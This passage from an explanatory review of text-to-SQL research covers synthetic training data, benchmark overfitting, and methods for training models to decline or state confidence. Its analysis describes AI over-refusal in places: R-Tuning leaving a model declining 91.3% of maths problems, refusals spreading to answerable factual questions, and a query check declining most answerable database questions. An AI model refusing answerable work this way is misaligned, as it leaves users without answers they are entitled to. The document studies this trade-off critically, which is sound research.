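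Lee and colleagues attribute the added filters and the wrong number of rows to the large share of complex queries in the training data. This is plausible, because a model trained mostly on long queries may tend to add conditions, and the keyword targets push the generated queries to be as complex as BIRD's. But the team did not test this explanation. They analyzed the errors of only one model, so the figures don't show whether Qwen2.5-3B would have added fewer filters after training on Spider or without fine-tuning. A direct test would vary the share of complex examples and count the unrequested filters.

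They trained two other models, one on 5,500 examples from Spider and one on a mixture with 5% from Spider. The table shows the results on Spider's test questions and on 2,000 held-out synthetic questions. Exact match requires the generated query to have the same text as the reference query. Result overlap measures how much of the data returned by the two queries agrees, from 0 to 1. The team did not report result overlap for the mixture.

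| Training data | Exact match, Spider | Exact match, synthetic | Result overlap, Spider | Result overlap, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 35.95% | 0.05% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic | 0.80% | 13.80% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 95% synthetic, 5% Spider | 27.10% | 13.60% | – | – |

The model trained on synthetic examples scored very low on Spider by exact match. If a third of the answers marked wrong were acceptable, its real accuracy was about 34%, close to its result overlap of 0.32. The order was reversed for a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, whose result overlap on Spider was 0.73 after synthetic training and 0.50 after training on Spider. Exact match therefore mostly measures whether a model has picked up Spider's style.

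This also explains how a few Spider examples could have such a large effect. They make up 5% of the mixture, or only 275 examples, which is too few to learn much SQL from but may be enough to learn how Spider's annotators write it. The team expects the mixture to reduce the unrequested filters as well, but does not report a count of them.

### Choosing which synthetic examples to keep

Most methods for generating examples discard queries that fail to run, but a query can run and still produce a meaningless result. Gao and colleagues give the example of a query about Californian schools that includes AVG(CDSCode), which averages the schools' identification numbers. A model trained on such examples learns to write queries with errors that the database doesn't detect.

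SemanticAgent tries to catch faulty pairs of questions and SQL queries by using a description of each database. A language model first writes down what the columns mean, which calculations make sense for them and how the tables relate. It then uses this description to write question-query pairs and check each one. If a pair breaks a rule, the model looks up the relevant part of the description and revises the pair.

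Gao's team compared this with three earlier methods by fine-tuning the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on equal numbers of examples from each.

| Source of the synthetic examples | BIRD development | Spider test |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 50.9% | 82.2% |
| CodeS | 57.2% | 82.8% |
| SynQL | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| OmniSQL's method | 59.8% | 84.9% |
| SemanticAgent | 62.4% | 86.1% |

SemanticAgent's 2.6-point lead on BIRD is smaller than the gap that faulty answer keys alone could cause. It had a similar lead with two larger models, so the lead is less likely to be due to chance. But on Spider's test questions, one of these larger models scored 88.2% with OmniSQL's method and 86.3% with SemanticAgent's.

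It is also unclear whether the checks caused the gain. When a language model judged how well the synthetic queries for BIRD matched their questions, SemanticAgent's examples scored 91.3%, the lowest of the four methods, while OmniSQL's scored 97.4%. SemanticAgent's examples were more varied and complex, which may have helped more than removing meaningless queries did.

FROST, a method described by Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, doesn't check whether an example is correct. It estimates whether training on the example would help the model with examples written by people. Training computes a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that determines how the weights will change. If g_s is the gradient of a synthetic example and g_h a running average of the gradients of human examples, one small training step of size η on the synthetic example lowers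 the loss on human examples by approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta\, \langle g_h,\, g_s\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. FROST starts with groups of examples and keeps a whole group if its average score is in the usual range or moderately above it. In other groups, it drops the lowest-scoring quarter of examples. It also drops those with extremely high scores, because examples with very high scores made training less stable in a related test on images.

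The test used a Qwen model with only half a billion weights, with 8,659 human examples from Spider and 34,636 synthetic ones from OmniSQL's collection. The figures are for Spider's development questions.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human examples only | 57.1% |
| Human and all synthetic examples | 64.8% |
| A random 20.4% of the synthetic examples removed | 64.1% |
| 20.4% removed by FROST | 65.7% |

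Adding the synthetic examples helped far more than filtering them. FROST's advantage over using all of them is 0.9 points, or about nine questions, and GREATS, another selection method, came within four questions of FROST. The result shows that this model didn't need a fifth of the synthetic examples, but not that those examples were wrong. FROST can keep an incorrect query that moves the weights in a useful direction, and if the human examples repeat a mistake, FROST may even favor synthetic examples that contain the same mistake.

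### General skill or one benchmark's habits

A higher score can mean that a model writes better SQL or that it has adapted to the way a benchmark's annotators phrase questions and write answers. Tests with reworded questions and unfamiliar databases help to separate the two. Gao and colleagues report such scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and for OmniSQL with the same number of weights:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder | OmniSQL | Gain |
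|---|---|---|---|
| Spider development questions | 73.4% | 81.2% | 7.8 |
| Spider, reworded with synonyms | 63.1% | 69.7% | 6.6 |
| Spider, without explicit column names | 66.7% | 76.2% | 9.5 |
| Scientific databases | 45.2% | 50.2% | 5.0 |
| Hospital records | 24.3% | 34.9% | 10.6 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite questions | 1.5% | 10.4% | 8.9 |

OmniSQL's training improved results about as much on the other tests as on Spider itself, so the gains were not specific to Spider. But the training did not make the model less sensitive to wording. Substituting synonyms lowered accuracy by 10.3 points before the training and by 11.5 points after it.

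SQLoom did much better in this respect. Fu and colleagues report that it lost at most 0.6 points on three altered versions of Spider, while systems that prompt larger models lost up to 12.1. They credit the training on matching phrases to pieces of SQL. When they trained on Spider and tested on BIRD, contrastive training added 8.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and 5.8 in the other direction. Different people annotated Spider and BIRD, so one benchmark's conventions can't easily explain these gains.

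Fine-tuning also teaches a model the required form of a task, which is simpler than SQL or a benchmark's habits. Before their reinforcement learning experiment, Rai and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 353 worked examples about the invented shops. Its accuracy on Spider rose from 12.6% to 29.1%, although Spider has different databases and kinds of questions. The examples showed the model how to run trial queries and submit a final one, so it probably learned mainly that procedure.

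For a company, the scores on hospital records are more relevant than those on Spider, and even after OmniSQL's training the model got almost two thirds of the hospital questions wrong. Gao's team reached 36.8% correct with about 100,000 synthetic examples in total, 5,000 of them made from the hospital databases themselves. Generating the same number of examples with OmniSQL's method gave 34.5%, practically the same as its full 2.5 million examples. Examples about the right database can therefore replace a very large number of general ones, and in this comparison having them mattered more than which method generated them.

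## Training a model to decline

Better training examples reduce the number of wrong queries, but even the best small models still write many. Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. This avoids errors, but the model may also decline questions it would have answered correctly.

### Three rewards instead of two

The earlier approach is supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning in 2023, in which developers find the training questions that a model can't answer and teach it to express uncertainty about them. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues tested a version in which the model answered each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", much as Gekhman and colleagues did in their experiment.

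Their own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule from OpenAI's paper with a threshold of 50%. The model responds to each training question several times, and GRPO computes an "advantage" for each response:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all responses to the same question. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

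Suppose one of six responses is right, three are wrong and two decline. The mean reward is (1 − 3)/6, or −1/3, so declining, which earns 0, is better than average and becomes more likely. If three are right and one is wrong, the mean is +1/3 and declining becomes less likely. Training therefore encourages the model to decline a question when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones.

A two-way reward scores declining the same as a wrong answer. If no response is right, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If even one response is right, declining becomes less likely.

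### Right, wrong and declined answers

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Each cell below shows the percentages of all CRAG questions that Llama answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

| Training | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 |
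| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 / 49.3 / 0 | 28.9 / 71.1 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 / 33.1 / 18.5 | 25.8 / 39.5 / 34.7 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |

With retrieval, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share of questions the model declined from 7.7% to 24.0%. Right answers also rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%, but the two-way reward raised them 3.7 points more, so this gain comes from reinforcement learning in general. TruthRL's share of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower than with the two-way reward.

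This comparison is better evidence for OpenAI's argument about grading than the one between two OpenAI models, because only the reward differs here. Llama almost stopped declining to answer under the two-way reward, but declined a quarter of the questions under the three-way reward. Both models in the study are small, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

Training a model to decline doesn't always increase its right answers. Without retrieval, Qwen's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%, and it declined two thirds of the questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Llama with retrieval answered 15.9% of questions wrong, down from 73.0%, but it got only 15.0% right.

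R-Tuning did much worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions. The original model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%, whereas after TruthRL it solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%. Excessive caution explains only part of R-Tuning's result. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG also damaged the model's mathematics, lowering its accuracy to 16.3%, so the R-Tuning model would probably have got many of the declined problems wrong.

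Developers can adjust how often a model declines by changing the reward for declining:

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining works best, but they judge this by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is what a reward of 0 optimizes. On these figures, a reward of 0.5 is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

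### Stating a confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right. The user can then decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts.

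Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60% confidence, it gets 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and −0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, it gets 1 when right and −1 when wrong, so its expected reward is only 0.20. In general, when an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

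Some other ways of grading confidence would lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, the expected reward in the example is 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence. They then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size, so 0 means perfect calibration.

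| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

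After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers. This suggests that its stated confidence was near 100% on almost every answer. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

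On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the calibration error was still 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is often too high. Good calibration is also not enough for deciding when to decline. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 62% would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but a user couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The trained model scored only 0.69 on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

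### How training on solvable problems removes refusals

Reinforcement learning usually relies on problems with a known solution, which never give the model a reason to decline. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested how this training affects a model's responses to unsolvable problems. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. All four then declined unsolvable problems less often. For example, the share of unsolvable word problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%.

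One example starts from a puzzle in which someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the answer could also be 37, since the numbers could run from 27 to 44. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

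To restore refusals, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and rewarded the model for declining them. The table shows the share of unsolvable problems each model declined after training, and its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Declined, solvable training only | Declined, 10% unsolvable | GSM8K, solvable training only | GSM8K, 10% unsolvable |
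|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model declined most unsolvable problems only once they made up 30% of its training data. At 50%, however, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%. Faulty training examples may explain part of this drop, since a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had not made the problem properly unsolvable.

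The refusals also spread to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the models may also have started to decline factual questions they could answer. The reward gives a score of zero both for declining a solvable problem and for getting it wrong, so training still favors guessing when a problem is solvable but too hard for the model.

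### Questions the database can't answer

A question can be unanswerable because the database lacks the data. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking an orchestra database "Which orchestra has the most members?" when no column stores the number of members. A model might count some other rows and return an orchestra's name, which would look like an answer.

The benchmark combines questions from four sources, including Spider and a hospital dataset called EHRSQL. Half of the test questions are unanswerable. Some of these refer to missing columns, while others require tasks that SQL can't do or knowledge that no database would hold. A model earns 1 point for a correct query or for declining an unanswerable question. It earns 0 for declining an answerable question and loses c points for a wrong query or for any query written for an unanswerable question.

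A system that declines everything scores 50 out of 100. With a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 results TrustSQL lists for other systems are higher, and the best is 51.4. The table breaks down the results on the hospital questions. Its second and third columns are calculated from the scores at penalties of 0 and 10.

| System | Correct query or justified refusal | Wrong query | Unnecessary refusal | Score at a penalty of 10 |
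|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0 |
| Filter for unanswerable questions, then a prompted model | 85.3% | 13.3% | 1.4% | −48.0 |
| The same, with a check of the finished query | 57.4% | 1.1% | 41.5% | 46.7 |
| Prompted model that declines when its attempts disagree | 73.4% | 2.8% | 23.8% | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned T5 that declines when its token probabilities are low | 85.3% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 36.6 |

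Checking the finished query removed almost all the errors, but the system then declined more than four in five answerable questions. The models in this test are old, and newer ones may well do better. Few companies would see as many unanswerable questions as this test had, and with fewer of them, declining everything would score much lower. A coded semantic layer avoids part of the problem by rejecting requests for undefined measures.

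### Declining before writing the query

A system can also decline earlier, while it selects the tables and columns for a query. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to list the tables a question requires. The model's probabilities did not help find errors because they were close to 100% for both right and wrong choices.

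The team instead trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect where a list first goes wrong. They combined the five best and set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to limit how many errors the system misses. When the classifiers detect a likely error, the system declines or asks the user.

On BIRD's development questions, the model chose exactly the right tables 79.7% of the time. With the classifiers, it attempted 68.1% of the questions and was right on 98.9% of those. For every 100 questions, this avoided about 19 errors but lost about 13 correct answers. Adding a second model that could overrule refusals reduced the correct answers lost to about 2, but also reduced the errors avoided to 11.

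These figures measure only whether the model chose the right tables. Even when the team supplied the correct tables and columns, the same kind of model wrote a correct query for only 66.2% of the questions. A query can use the right table and still filter on 'Germany' or divide by the wrong total. The guarantee also depends on the labels used to judge queries. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* argues that these labels determine the error risk that conformal methods report, and many of BIRD's reference queries are faulty.

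Instead of declining, the system could get help from a person, who only had to answer yes or no about whether a table or column was relevant. It chose the right tables for 96.2% of a sample of questions with help from students who had no SQL experience, and for 98.3% with help from experienced students.

### Checking a query by changing the question

Other methods let the model write a query, then check it for signs of error. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* uses the simplest check, comparing the names in the query with the schema before the query runs, but this finds only tables, columns and functions that don't exist. *SQLens* combines signals from the database and the model to detect silent errors, and reports an F1 score 25.78% higher than the best method in which a model judges its own queries.

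Another approach, metamorphic testing, changes the question in a way that should have a predictable effect on the result. *MT-Teql* (2020) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of some number x, but sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), so a program that returns two different values has a bug. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies 17 such rules in a method called SQLHD.

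One rule replaces "greater than" in a question with "not less than", which can't make the result smaller. In the shop from the earlier examples, three orders are worth more than €100 and four are worth not less than €100. Suppose a model answers the first question correctly but leaves out the "not" in the second and writes amount < 100. The number of orders falls from three to two, and SQLHD reports a hallucination even though the original query was right. This false alarm is possible because a smaller result shows only that at least one of the two queries is wrong.

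An error can pass the check if the model repeats it. If both questions are about German orders and the model filters on 'Germany' each time, both queries return 0 and nothing looks wrong. The rule therefore works better when the model misreads a question than when it doesn't know which values the database stores.

One of the team's own examples, a request for the major and age of every student who doesn't own a cat, has a similar weakness. The model's query returned 35 rows when "Show me" was added to the front of the request, but failed or returned nothing without it. The mismatch correctly indicates an error, but the query that returned 35 rows is also wrong, because its LEFT JOIN keeps every student, including the cat owners.

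The team tested SQLHD on altered questions from Spider and BIRD with five models or systems. It caught between 82% and 98% of the hallucinations, and between 55% and 72% of the queries it flagged were hallucinations. (These figures follow the interpretation in the paper's discussion. Under its formal definitions, a correct query is the thing to detect.) If a company blocked every flagged query, between 28 and 45 of every 100 blocked queries would therefore be correct. Each check also requires the model to answer at least one more question.

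### When declining is worth it

Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Another declines 20 of them. It would have got 5 of those right and 15 wrong, so it ends with 65 right and 15 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the first model scores 70 − 30c and the second 65 − 15c. The second model scores higher when 15c is greater than 5, so declining helps if a wrong answer loses more than a third of what a right one earns.

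The break-even cost is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong ones avoided. If the second model declined 20 questions at random, it would lose 14 right answers and avoid only 6 wrong ones, and a wrong answer would have to cost more than 2.3 points. The same calculation works for the measured results:

| Method | Right answers lost per 100 | Wrong answers avoided per 100 | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
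|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL instead of the two-way reward, Llama with retrieval | 3.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 |
| Declining during the choice of tables, BIRD | 12.8 | 19.1 | 0.7 |
| The same, with a second model overruling refusals | 2.2 | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| Check of the finished query, hospital questions | 27.9 | 12.3 | 2.3 |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that declining can be worthwhile even when the penalty for an error is fairly small. For the choice of tables, a company should let the second model overrule refusals unless the penalty for a wrong choice is more than about 1.3 points. Without the second model, the system avoids 8.2 more errors but loses 10.6 more good answers.

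The calculation gives no penalty for a declined question, but someone may have to answer it by hand. If each refusal loses half a point, the 20 refusals in the example lose 10 points, and the break-even penalty for a wrong answer rises from a third of a point to 1 point. Without a penalty for refusals, the second model's score is negative once a wrong answer loses more than 65/15, or about 4.3 points. A bank that would penalize errors more heavily than that would do better not to use either model for these questions.
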